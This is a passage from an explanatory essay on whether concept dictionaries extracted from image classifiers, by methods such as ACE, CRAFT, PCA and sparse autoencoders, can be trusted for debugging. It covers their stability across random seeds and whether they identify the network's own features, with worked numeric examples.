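# Whether concept dictionaries from vision models can be trusted for debugging and model improvement

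## What a concept dictionary is, and what relying on one assumes

A concept dictionary is a list of directions in the internal activity of an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a picture to a class such as "zebra" or "police van". An algorithm finds the directions but returns only numbers, so people look at the images in which each direction is strongest and give it a name, such as "fur", "grass" or "hospital tag". Concept dictionaries belong to interpretability, the field that studies what trained neural networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. Researchers have worked on them for image models since the late 2010s. Engineers hope to use them to find and repair faults in models, and companies and regulators may want them to explain why a system made a given decision.

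The older tool for this job is the heatmap, which colours the pixels that most affect the output. It shows where the model found something important, but not what it found. *CRAFT*, a 2023 conference paper by Fel, Picard and colleagues, gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a classifier labelled "shovel". A heatmap picks out a region of the picture, while the paper's concept dictionary breaks the prediction into the concepts "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people wear when they clear snow from a driveway. An engineer can act on this explanation if it is true.

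### From pixels to a class score

A classifier takes in pixels and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The classifier computes these scores through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for an image, or for a patch of it, is called an activation.

In a convolutional network, the standard design of the 2010s, a layer produces a grid of activations, one at each position, that roughly matches the layout of the picture. Near the end, the network averages these activations over the grid. For each class, the last layer then multiplies every number in the average by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant, with weights and a constant specific to that class. A vision transformer, the design behind many newer models, cuts the image into patches of fixed size and turns each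 patch into a vector. Its layers then mix information between the patches. DINOv2 is a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images, and engineers can add a classifier to it. The version studied in *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produces 261 activations of 768 numbers each for every image.

Either kind of network can be split at any layer into a first part that maps an image to activations and a second part that maps those activations to class scores. A concept dictionary describes the activations at that layer.

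Some artificial neurons respond to one kind of thing, but many are "polysemantic", which means that they respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. This is one reason why *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features as directions, an idea researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across the neurons in a layer, and how far an activation extends along it measures how strongly the feature is present. Since a space can hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, a layer of 768 neurons could in principle represent thousands of features, provided that only a few are present at once.

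A separate and stronger argument for linear concepts applies to the last layer. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, point out that when only a weighted sum remains to be computed, the rest of the network can use only linear structure. They conclude that concepts there should be linear, though a concept may be a plane or a larger flat subspace as well as a single direction. In earlier layers, non-linear steps still follow, so this argument doesn't apply and linearity is a working assumption. Fel, Wang and colleagues adopted that assumption as their baseline for DINOv2 but ended up proposing that concepts may be bounded regions around typical examples.

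### One equation, several constraints

To extract a dictionary, a researcher runs a collection of images, the probe set, through the first part of the network and stacks the activations in a table A. The table has n rows, one for each image or patch, and d columns, one for each neuron. The aim is to write it as a product of two other tables:

A ≈ ZD

D is the dictionary. Each of its k rows is an atom, a direction given by d numbers. Z holds the codes. It has n rows and k columns, and each entry is how strongly one atom is present in one activation. The equation therefore approximates every activation as a weighted sum of atoms. The algorithm picks Z and D to minimise ‖A − ZD‖², the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the rebuilt ones.

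*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the main extraction methods all solve this one problem, though their inventors had presented them as quite different procedures. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) says the methods "only differ in their constraints". The constraints matter more than "only" suggests, since they determine which dictionary a method finds. Without a constraint, the equation has infinitely many solutions, because one can mix the atoms in almost any proportions, undo the mixing in the codes, and get exactly the same product.

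| Method | Algorithm | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | k-means clustering | Each activation gets exactly one atom, with code 1 |
| PCA-based methods | Principal component analysis | Atoms have length 1 and stand at right angles; codes may be negative |
| ICE and CRAFT | Non-negative matrix factorisation | No negative numbers in the codes or the atoms |
| Sparse autoencoders | A small trained network | An encoder computes the codes, and only a few may differ from zero |

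The earliest of these is ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations), introduced by Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. ACE takes images of one class and cuts each of them up at three resolutions, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, object parts and whole objects. It resizes every segment to the size of a full image, runs it through the network and clusters the activations. The centre of each cluster serves as an atom, and ACE discards segments that are far from any centre. In the paper's police van example, asphalt appears in nearly every photograph and forms a cluster, while a patch of grass from a single photograph does not. The weakness of the constraint is that a segment can count as fur or as grass, but not as a mixture of the two.

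Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most. For a given number of atoms, no other method reconstructs the activations more accurately. Fel, Boutin and colleagues note that because the method looks for variation, it may not identify a dog's head as a concept for the class "dog" if every picture contains one. The method also assumes that concept directions are perpendicular, which is doubtful because nothing in training forces related features, such as different parts of an animal, to be perpendicular to one another.

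Non-negative factorisation suits networks whose layers replace negative numbers with zero, as many do. It builds each activation only by adding atoms, so the atoms tend to resemble parts. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (ICE; Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) applies it to the activation at every grid position. Zhang and colleagues also tried k-means and PCA in the same framework and settled on the non-negative version. Some later papers, including Rocchi and colleagues', list ICE under PCA. CRAFT works on random crops of images and averages over positions before it factorises. It draws its probe set from the images that the network assigns to a class, whatever their true label, because a set of correctly classified images could hide the failures. If an atom looks muddled, CRAFT takes the images in which it is strong and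 factorises them again at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. For a new image, the dictionary stays fixed and the algorithm solves only for the codes.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns to produce the codes and learns the dictionary D at the same time. Its encoder multiplies an activation by a table of weights, adds a constant, and sets all but the strongest results to zero, which gives the codes. Its decoder multiplies the codes by D. Engineers can train an SAE with the same software and hardware as any other neural network, so it can handle much larger dictionaries. Zhang and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 atoms per class, while Fel, Wang and colleagues trained one dictionary of 32,000 atoms on 1.4 million images of every kind, with eight atoms active in each patch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to research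 on sparse coding in the 1990s. Its recent use began with language models, and vision researchers then adopted it. Two training runs on the same data can produce noticeably different dictionaries, a known weakness that the next section discusses.

### When a person supplies the concept

All of these methods reverse the order of an earlier one, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). In TCAV, a person starts with a concept and then looks for its direction. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst collects some photographs of striped things, perhaps 30 from a search engine, and a batch of random photographs. A linear classifier learns to use the model's activations to distinguish the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the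 concept activation vector, or CAV, for "striped".

The test then moves each zebra image's activation a tiny step along the CAV and records whether the zebra score rises. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images whose zebra score rises. Because any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with typically 500 different random batches and reject a CAV whose TCAV scores are inconsistent across runs.

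With TCAV, the analyst knows from the start what the direction means, or at least has the photographs that define it. But TCAV can only test concepts that someone has already thought of, which is why Ghorbani and colleagues automated the search. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, similarly argue that audits leave unstudied any part of the model that the expected concepts do not cover, and that this part may contain spurious concepts. A spurious concept is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task, such as a tag that one hospital leaves in its X-ray images. An engineer who has never noticed the tag will not collect 30 pictures of it, but might still find it in an extracted dictionary. This is the main attraction of extraction. The drawback is that the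 atoms are unlabeled, so someone has to guess what each one means.

A third approach is to fix the meanings in advance, without looking inside the network. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) defines its dictionary in the input itself, for example as short edges of known angle and size, and then computes how much each edge contributes to the prediction. Such a dictionary is the same for every model, so it does not describe the features that any particular model has formed.

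### Grass and fur

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a layer with only two neurons. Suppose that an extraction has returned two atoms, which people have named "grass" and "fur":

grass = (1, 0)

fur = (0.6, 0.8)

A photograph of a dog on a lawn produces the activation (2.2, 1.6). This equals one unit of grass plus two units of fur, (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8), so the codes are 1 for grass and 2 for fur.

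Suppose the class "dog" has the weights (0.5, 1). Leaving out the constant, its score is 0.5 × 2.2 + 1 × 1.6 = 2.7. We can divide this score between the concepts by applying the class weights to each atom separately. One unit of grass adds 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.5, and one unit of fur adds 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.1. With one unit of grass and two of fur, grass contributes 0.5 and fur contributes 2.2, which add up to 2.7. An explanation for a user might read "mostly fur, with a little grass."

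This division also works at the last layer of real networks, but real activations seldom equal a sum of atoms exactly, so the score also includes a part that comes from the remainder. Zhang and colleagues write that part out explicitly, and Vielhaben and colleagues treat it as one more concept so that the contributions always add up to the full score. At this layer, one unit of an atom changes a class's score by the same amount in every image. Multiplying that amount by the atom's average code over many images gives a measure of concept importance, which is how much the atom contributes to the class output. At earlier layers the amount varies from image to image, so researchers have to estimate importance in other ways. CRAFT varies the codes and measures how much of the resulting variation in the output is due to each atom.

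TCAV would give a different result on the same example. A small step towards grass raises the dog score at a rate of 0.5, and one towards fur raises it at 1.1. Both rates are positive for every image, so both concepts get the maximum TCAV score of 1. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the sign of the effect and not its size.

How much credit a concept gets also depends on the other atoms in the dictionary. If the grass atom stays and a second atom at (0, 1) replaces fur, the codes become 2.2 and 1.6. The two atoms again reconstruct the activation exactly, and the score is still 2.7. Neither dictionary contains a negative number, so both satisfy the constraint behind ICE and CRAFT. Yet the contribution of grass rises from 0.5 to 1.1, although its atom is unchanged. ACE's rule, applied to the original pair, would assign the photograph to the nearer atom, fur, with a code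 of 1. That accounts for 1.1 of the score, leaves 1.6 unexplained, and gives grass no credit.

### Six premises

Go back to the hospital tag. A classifier reads chest X-rays, and its dictionary contains an atom whose strongest images all show the tag. The engineer reports that the network has been diagnosing pneumonia from the tag and that removing the atom will cure it. Writers on interpretability rarely set out what a report like this takes for granted, but the argument seems to need six premises:

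1. The dictionary is reproducible. A second extraction would return the same atoms.
2. The atoms are the network's own features, and not products of the extraction method.
3. The classifier uses them to reach its scores.
4. People read them correctly.
5. The dictionary covers the faults that matter.
6. Acting on an atom changes the model as intended.

These assumptions can fail separately, though a gallery of convincing pictures makes it easy to treat them as one. For example, running PCA twice on the same activations gives the same directions, so the result is reproducible. But PCA requires those directions to be at right angles, and the network may have no features that lie along them.

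A concept can also be present in an activation without affecting a class's score. In the example above, a unit of fur would add 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 to the score of another class with weights (0.8, −0.6). Fur would still be in the activation with a code of 2, and the strongest images for the atom would still show only fur, but removing fur would not change this class's score. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the general point that coherent example images may not by themselves establish that a feature influences what the model does.

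Reading is unreliable when two things always occur together in the probe set. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation model whose training data includes doctors who are all men, and no other men. Neurons that respond to "doctor" and to "male" would look identical on that data, but only one of them would be evidence of bias. Similarly, if every X-ray with the hospital tag also came from the same portable scanner, an engineer might name an atom "hospital tag" when it responds to the grain of the scanner's images.

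Coverage depends on what the dictionary leaves out, and a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that it leaves out nothing important. The error is summed over the whole probe set, so a tag that appears in one image out of a thousand adds almost nothing to it, and omitting an atom for that tag barely raises the error. ACE discards rare segments on purpose. This makes its concepts cleaner, but it can also hide a rare fault that an engineer is looking for.

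The obvious way to act on an atom is to subtract it from the activation. Removing the fur from (2.2, 1.6) leaves (1, 0). But the network computes every class's score from the same two numbers, so nearly every score changes, including those of classes for which fur was legitimate evidence. The network may also carry the same signal along another route that the dictionary does not show.

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating interpretability methods on five dimensions: faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Most of the six premises correspond to at least one of these. Stability corresponds to reproducibility, and faithfulness and causal validity both bear on whether the classifier uses the atoms. Human interpretability covers the premise about reading atoms. It also covers part of the premise about action, because it includes a measure of how much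 more often people fix an error when they have the explanation. Completeness is the poorest match. For SAEs, Barez and colleagues would measure it by how well the codes rebuild the activations and preserve the model's performance, but a dictionary can do well on both without an atom for the tag.

### Three uses, and what an error costs in each

How many of the premises must hold depends on what the dictionary is used for. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to name who should act on an explanation and what decision it supports, because developers, clinicians and policymakers use explanations differently. For concept dictionaries, it is useful to distinguish uses by how serious a mistake would be. An atom may be a lead for an engineer to check, a basis for changing a model, or evidence offered to an outsider.

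| Premise | Lead to check | Basis for a change | Evidence for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictionary is reproducible | No | Only if someone must repeat the repair | Yes |
| The atoms are the network's own | No | Yes | Yes |
| The classifier uses them | No | Yes | Yes |
| People read them correctly | Roughly | Yes | Yes |
| The dictionary covers the faults | The fault in question | The fault in question | Every fault that the claim rules out |
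| Acting on an atom works as intended | No | Yes | Only if the claim is about a repair |

A false lead from a concept dictionary wastes an afternoon, but an engineer can test it directly. One who suspects the hospital tag can paste it into X-rays of healthy lungs and see whether the diagnosis changes. The result doesn't depend on the dictionary, so it doesn't matter whether a second extraction would have found the same atom. The fault does have to appear somewhere in the dictionary, under a name accurate enough to suggest what to test. Too many false leads would still make the dictionary less useful than looking through the misclassified images. An engineer who finds nothing suspicious in the dictionary and concludes that the model is sound is now relying on full coverage, perhaps without noticing.

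Mistakes do more harm when the team uses the dictionary to change the model. The repair may damage classes that worked, or the fault may remain while the team believes it is fixed. If an atom blends the tag with the texture of diseased lung, removing it removes both. Lee and colleagues hold that a proper debugging claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention, and clear criteria for success or failure. It seems that a team with a good enough test of the repaired model need not care whether the atom was truly the network's own. In that case, though, the test justifies the change and the dictionary is only a source of leads. The premises matter to the extent that the team relies on the dictionary for what its tests don't cover. Reproducibility matters less for a single repair than when the team retrains the model and has to find the atom again.

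Outsiders such as regulators, courts and patients are in the weakest position, because they usually cannot rerun the extraction or paste tags into X-rays, and errors harm people who had no hand in the analysis. The company also chooses which dictionary to show. If ten extractions give ten different accounts of the same decision, it can present the most flattering one without lying, so reproducibility matters much more here than in the search for leads. The claims are often negative too. "The model does not rely on the patient's ethnicity" is a statement about every atom in the dictionary and, worse, about every feature that has no atom. European law creates part of the demand for such statements, and CRAFT cites it among its motives.

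## Whether a second extraction gives the same concepts

Most extraction algorithms start from random choices, which are determined by a number called the seed. An SAE starts with random weights and is trained on data in a random order, while k-means and non-negative factorisation usually start from a random guess. If an engineer repeats the extraction on the same network and images with a different seed and gets a different list of concepts, at least part of the original list was a result of those random choices.

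### How to compare two dictionaries

Two runs can return the same atoms in a different order, so a comparison has to pair them up first. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, define the stability of two dictionaries as the average cosine similarity of their atoms under the best one-to-one pairing:

stability(D, D′) = the largest value, over all pairings π, of (1/k) × Σ cos(dᵢ, d′π(i))

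Here k is the number of atoms in each dictionary, and π(i) is the atom paired with atom i. When atoms have length 1, the cosine similarity of two atoms is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing without trying every one.

The atoms in the earlier example were grass = (1, 0) and fur = (0.6, 0.8). If a second run returns (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), grass has similarities of 0.8 and 0 with the new atoms, and fur has 0.96 and 0.8. Pairing fur with (0.8, 0.6), its closest match, leaves grass with (0, 1) and gives an average of 0.48. Pairing grass with (0.8, 0.6) and fur with (0, 1) gives a higher average of 0.8, so the stability is 0.8. Some papers drop the one-to-one rule and compare each atom with its nearest neighbour. That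 would give 0.88 here, because grass and fur would both be matched to (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) would be ignored.

Fel and colleagues ran several extraction methods four times each on the same 1.28 million photographs, changing only the random seed between runs. The table shows their results for DINOv2 with dictionaries of 2,000 atoms. R² is the percentage of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces.

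| Method | Stability | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE, which penalises large codes | 0.710 | 83.9 |
| TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest codes | 0.542 | 89.5 |
| JumpReLU SAE, which learns a threshold for each atom | 0.539 | 89.9 |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 0.925 | 67.4 |
| Convex non-negative factorisation | 0.933 | 55.5 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3 |

The two factorisation methods are variants that can handle the negative numbers in DINOv2's activations. They are far more stable than the ordinary SAEs, but they lose a third or more of the variation. The TopK SAE loses less of the variation but is less stable. Fel and colleagues take its stability score to mean, "as a first approximation", that a rerun keeps half of the concepts and replaces the other half with new, unrelated ones. They saw a similar trend when they altered 5 or 10 percent of the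 dataset.

### Building atoms out of real activations

An ordinary SAE can place an atom anywhere, including in directions where the network never produces an activation. Fel and colleagues argue that this freedom lets small differences between runs grow into different dictionaries. Their relaxed archetypal SAE limits it in three steps:

1. K-means reduces the activations of the whole dataset to 32,000 cluster centres. Each centre is an average of real activations, and the centres stay fixed from then on.
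2. Each atom is a weighted average of the centres, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1.
3. Each atom may then move a small distance away from that average, up to a set limit.

In symbols, D = WC + Λ, where C holds the centres, W the weights and Λ the small deviations. Training adjusts W, Λ and the encoder that computes the codes. With centres at (2, 0) and (1, 2), equal weights put an atom at (1.5, 1), and changing the weights can only move it along the line between the two centres. Λ is included because cluster centres do not reach the outer edge of the data, so weighted averages of them cannot reconstruct the most extreme activations well.

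The relaxed archetypal SAE seems much more stable than the TopK SAE that it modifies, with almost no loss in R². Its stability is 0.927 against 0.542, and its R² is 89.3 against 89.5. Fel and colleagues also report that its atoms do better on tests of whether they match known directions and objects, but those tests address the separate question of whether the concepts are the network's own.

### What an average of 0.54 can mean

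The score doesn't show that half of the concepts survive, because different sets of matches can have the same average. Matches of 1, 1, 0.08 and 0.08 average 0.54, and two of the four concepts survive. Four matches of 0.54 have the same average, but no concept survives, because each one's direction is 57 degrees away from that of its match. *Archetypal SAE* includes at least one intermediate match like this. For the class "rabbit", the second most important concept in one run had a similarity of only 0.58 with its match in another, and Fel and colleagues count it as having no counterpart.

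It is better to look at the atoms one by one, as *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) did for CLIP, a vision model trained on captioned images. For a standard SAE with 12,288 atoms, the average match was 0.525, close to the TopK figure above. About 4,000 atoms, a third of the total, had an average match above 0.7 in the other runs. That threshold is lenient, because two atoms with a similarity of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart.

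Duplicate atoms can also raise the average. In one version of Choi and colleagues' method, more than 5,500 of the 12,288 atoms were near-copies of others, and the stability was 0.85. When they added a penalty for such copies, almost all the duplicates disappeared and the stability fell to 0.78. The dictionary with the lower stability is better because it has room for thousands more concepts.

A more basic problem is that a method that ignored the network and always returned the same dictionary would have a perfect stability of 1, but would give an engineer no information about the network. Agreement between runs is evidence about the network only if the runs could have produced different dictionaries.

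### The shared starting point

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) argues that the archetypal SAE comes close to this degenerate case. In the SAE's code, each atom starts as one of the cluster centres, and every run uses the same centres. Two runs therefore have identical dictionaries before training, and a high score at the end may only mean that the atoms didn't move far. Two runs of an ordinary SAE start from unrelated random atoms, so they score high only if training makes their dictionaries similar.

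To separate the two effects, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting centres. They used Fel and colleagues' published example, which takes DINOv2 activations from photographs of rabbits. Converted from distances to stabilities, their results were 0.57 for the ordinary SAE with random starts, 0.76 for the archetypal SAE, and 0.93 for the ordinary SAE with the shared start, which also reconstructed the activations slightly better than the archetypal SAE did. In this setting, the shared start explains the whole gain, and the restriction to weighted averages made the runs agree less.

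Brzozowski and Chung also ran the experiment in reverse, giving archetypal SAEs random starting atoms. They used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and measured a nearest-neighbour distance in which 0 means identical dictionaries. The archetypal runs began 0.88 apart and ended 0.35 apart, while two ordinary SAEs ended 0.17 apart. They call this movement towards a common solution "stabilisation". In their view, only stabilisation shows that the data, rather than the experimental set-up, determines the dictionary.

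They also object to the cosine itself, which measures angles from the origin. If all activations share a large common component, atoms built from them point in roughly the same direction, so unrelated atoms look alike. For DINOv2, the average similarity between two different cluster centres was 0.30, and it fell to about zero when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. *Archetypal SAE* describes a standardisation step that would have had the same effect, but they did not find it in the public code. That code may differ from the code that produced the published table, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.927 comes from the shared component.

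The vision half of this critique rests on one class of images and one set of training settings, and Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that the archetypal restriction might help under others. Still, the 0.927 is weak evidence that DINOv2's activations favour those particular atoms until someone repeats the comparison with freshly computed centres for every run. Choi and colleagues left the archetypal SAE out of their own comparison because they could not get stable enough results from it. A shared start is still useful to an engineer who only wants to find the same atom again next month, and an ordinary SAE is enough for that purpose.

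### Later attempts to make runs agree

Runs should agree if the dictionary is identifiable, meaning that the data and the method's assumptions allow only one dictionary, up to order and scale. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, also require the codes to be reproducible, and prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee this. In the example of the dog on the lawn, the atoms for grass and fur reconstruct the activation exactly, but so do grass and (0, 1). Even if every run returns all three atoms, one encoder may therefore report fur where another doesn't.

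Nelson and colleagues show that the dictionary and codes are both nearly identifiable if the reconstruction is accurate enough, the atoms that could be active together are distinct enough, and the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, with no two always occurring together. Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) allows negative codes and adds a penalty that pushes atoms that could be active together closer to perpendicular.

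The iSAE's gains on DINOv2 were modest. Its dictionary stability was 0.846, compared with 0.836 for a TopK SAE. The stability of the codes improved more. Each patch has 40 active atoms, and the overlap that Nelson and colleagues report implies that two TopK runs shared roughly 27 of them and two iSAE runs roughly 30. The reconstruction error rose slightly. A version with a more powerful encoder had the lowest error and the least stable dictionary.

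The baseline result is more surprising. Nelson and colleagues got 0.836 from a TopK SAE on DINOv2, while Fel and colleagues got 0.542. The dictionaries differ in size (4,096 atoms against 2,000) and in how they were trained. Nelson and colleagues, for instance, scale all activations to the same length and start the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder. They note that stability depends heavily on such choices. The widely quoted figure of about 0.5 seems to describe one way of training a TopK SAE rather than TopK SAEs in general.

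Choi and colleagues change how the codes are computed during training. A standard encoder produces them in a single step, often inaccurately, and training then adjusts the atoms to fit the inaccurate codes. Their method, ConSDL, instead solves for the best codes for each activation separately before every dictionary update. They compared it with six kinds of SAE on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two small language models, with three seeds each. The seeds changed both the starting weights and the data order, so the objection about shared starting weights doesn't apply.

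Averaged over the four models, ConSDL had a dictionary stability of 0.84, and the codes of matched atoms had a correlation of 0.78. It beat the best rival by only 1.9 percent on dictionaries but by 13.3 percent on codes. For the largest CLIP dictionary, it took about ten times as much computing time per activation as a TopK SAE. Using artificial data they had made with known atoms, Choi and colleagues found that methods whose runs agreed more also recovered more of the truth, with a correlation of 0.90 for dictionaries, but they caution that agreement alone doesn't establish recovery.

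Much of the other evidence comes from language models and may not carry over to vision. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30 percent of atoms recurred across seeds in an SAE with 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B. They also found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than standard ones, which fits the vision results in the table above.

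*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) proposes a remedy that needs little extra computation. An SAE uses one direction to detect a concept and another, the atom, to rebuild the activation, and nothing forces the two to correspond. Aligned training fixes their dot product at 1 for every atom. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, this made two runs agree more closely on the nearest-neighbour measure, from early in training onwards.

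Two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well and still have few closely matching atoms. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found this in language models by comparing SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, or pieces of text. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but just 2 percent of its atoms had a strict match in the reference, meaning a similarity above 0.7 for both the atom and its detecting direction. Training on 50 million tokens raised the share to only 29 percent.

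Even these percentages may overstate how well the two dictionaries agree. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be unlikely among thousands of atoms unless the runs started from the same weights. According to their theory, more data removes sampling noise, but two runs will return the same atoms only if training also finds the best solution and that solution is unique.

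### Single atoms and the space they span

Two runs may produce different atoms that span the same subspace. For example, the pair (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) has no atom in common with the pair (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), but weighted sums of either pair can produce every point in the plane. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that much of the instability in SAEs is of this kind.

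They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2 with different seeds, and estimated for each atom the probability that another run contains a match of at least 0.7. About half of the atoms came back in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about a tenth in 5 percent or fewer. Longer training reduced this unstable group but left it at about 8 percent even after 10 billion tokens. (Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching picked out almost the same atoms, so the choice between them mattered little here.)

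The main directions spanned by the unstable atoms in one run also fitted the unstable atoms of other runs well, so these atoms were not random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 nearly every time, but atoms for the features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. They also found that removing unstable atoms from the GPT-2 dictionaries did little harm to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones.

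This explains seed dependence well, but it is of limited help in debugging a model. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable atoms fill about 60 percent as many dimensions as the whole layer has, so tracing a fault to their shared space is too imprecise to diagnose it. The unstable atoms were also rarer, active on 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. If vision models behave the same way, a rare signal such as a hospital tag is more likely than a common one to end up with an unstable atom. The removal experiments don't rule out an important effect from such an atom, because they measure the average effect of randomly chosen atoms, and one atom could still decide the diagnosis in a few X-rays.

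For vision, the nearest evidence comes from Choi and colleagues, who grouped the atoms of their CLIP dictionaries into clusters and compared the cluster centres across ConSDL runs. With 192 atoms to a cluster, the agreement score was 1, meaning that different runs agreed as closely as two clusterings of the same dictionary. With three atoms to a cluster, the score was 0.88. Dictionary size also affects how finely concepts are split. A small ConSDL dictionary had one atom for golden retrievers, while a dictionary four times as large had six related atoms for features such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. A claim about a single retriever atom would therefore not hold across dictionary sizes, although the broader claim that CLIP represents something about retrievers would.

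### What a stability report should contain

A team that relies on a dictionary should report how many seeds it ran and what the seeds changed. The seeds should change every random choice, including the starting atoms and any k-means step. Three or four runs give only a rough estimate of stability. An atom that recurs in each run with probability 0.8 will still appear in all four further runs 41 percent of the time, and so look stable.

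The images need to vary as well, because repeated runs on one probe set show only how much the dictionary depends on the random seed. If the hospital tag appears in one X-ray out of a thousand, a random probe set of 1,000 images will contain no tags 37 percent of the time. Every run on such a set would produce a dictionary without a tag atom, whatever the seed. Extracting again from new probe sets would expose the problem.

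The report should give the matches atom by atom, after removing duplicates and subtracting the mean activation. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) is a useful example because it reports the average similarity alongside the share of atoms with a match above 0.7 and the share that pass a stricter test on both encoder and decoder. A random baseline helps readers judge these numbers, because the best match among thousands of candidates will be somewhat similar to any atom by chance. The report should include a separate similarity score for any atom that the team's argument depends on.

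Finally, the team should check whether the second dictionary leads to the same conclusion, because similar atoms can support different ones. In the earlier example, replacing fur with (0, 1) more than doubled the credit given to grass, even though the two dictionaries have a stability of 0.9 and match perfectly on grass. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test on the model's output, as well as how many have a high cosine similarity.

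It also helps to find out which stage of the analysis causes the variation. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), which uses patient records rather than images, first retrains only the dictionary, then holds it fixed and retrains only the part that selects the important concepts. The importance rankings from the second stage had a correlation of 0.87 across seeds. For the X-ray classifier, the most useful line in the report would be something like "the tag was among the five most important concepts for pneumonia in nine runs out of ten". If the count were two out of ten, the team could not present the tag as a stable finding, but it would still be worth checking.

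## Whether the extracted concepts are the network's own

Two extractions can agree and both be wrong. PCA, for example, always returns perpendicular directions, even when the network's features are not perpendicular. A dictionary is identifiable if it is the only one that the data and the method's assumptions allow. An identifiable dictionary is also stable, meaning that repeated runs produce the same result, as long as the algorithm finds the best solution. A stable dictionary may not be identifiable, though, because runs can also agree when they share a starting point. Even an identifiable dictionary contains the network's own features only if the method's assumptions are true of that network.

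### Two accounts of one photograph

Recall the two dictionaries that explained the photograph of the dog on the lawn, whose activation is (2.2, 1.6):

| | Grass (1, 0) and fur (0.6, 0.8) | Grass (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | 1 and 2 | 2.2 and 1.6 |
| Active atoms | 2 | 2 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Dog score | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Part of the score due to grass | 0.5 (19 percent) | 1.1 (41 percent) |

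The usual checks don't distinguish between these dictionaries, yet an engineer who worries that the classifier relies on lawns might act on the second account and ignore the first. There are also infinitely many dictionaries in between, because any direction between fur and (0, 1) can serve as the second atom. The credit for grass can take any value from 0.5 to 1.1.

More photographs may distinguish the two dictionaries. A dog on a bare floor might produce the activation (0.6, 0.8), which requires one atom in the first dictionary and two in the second. A method that favours few active atoms would then select the first, but only if the probe set includes fur without grass. If every dog stands on a lawn, with grass and fur always in the same proportions, the sparsest dictionary has a single atom along (2.2, 1.6) for "dog on a lawn", and the explanation no longer shows the separate contribution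 of grass.

### When a method can recover the truth

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) derived conditions that remove this kind of ambiguity. They assume that a fixed number of components, such as the colour of a bird's wing and the length of its beak, generate each image, and that the network encodes each component along its own direction. An algorithm identifies the components if it is guaranteed to recover the true amount of each one from every activation, except that the components may be in a different order and each may be multiplied by a constant. They consider this a minimal requirement. If a method can't recover known components, there is little reason to trust it when the components are unknown.

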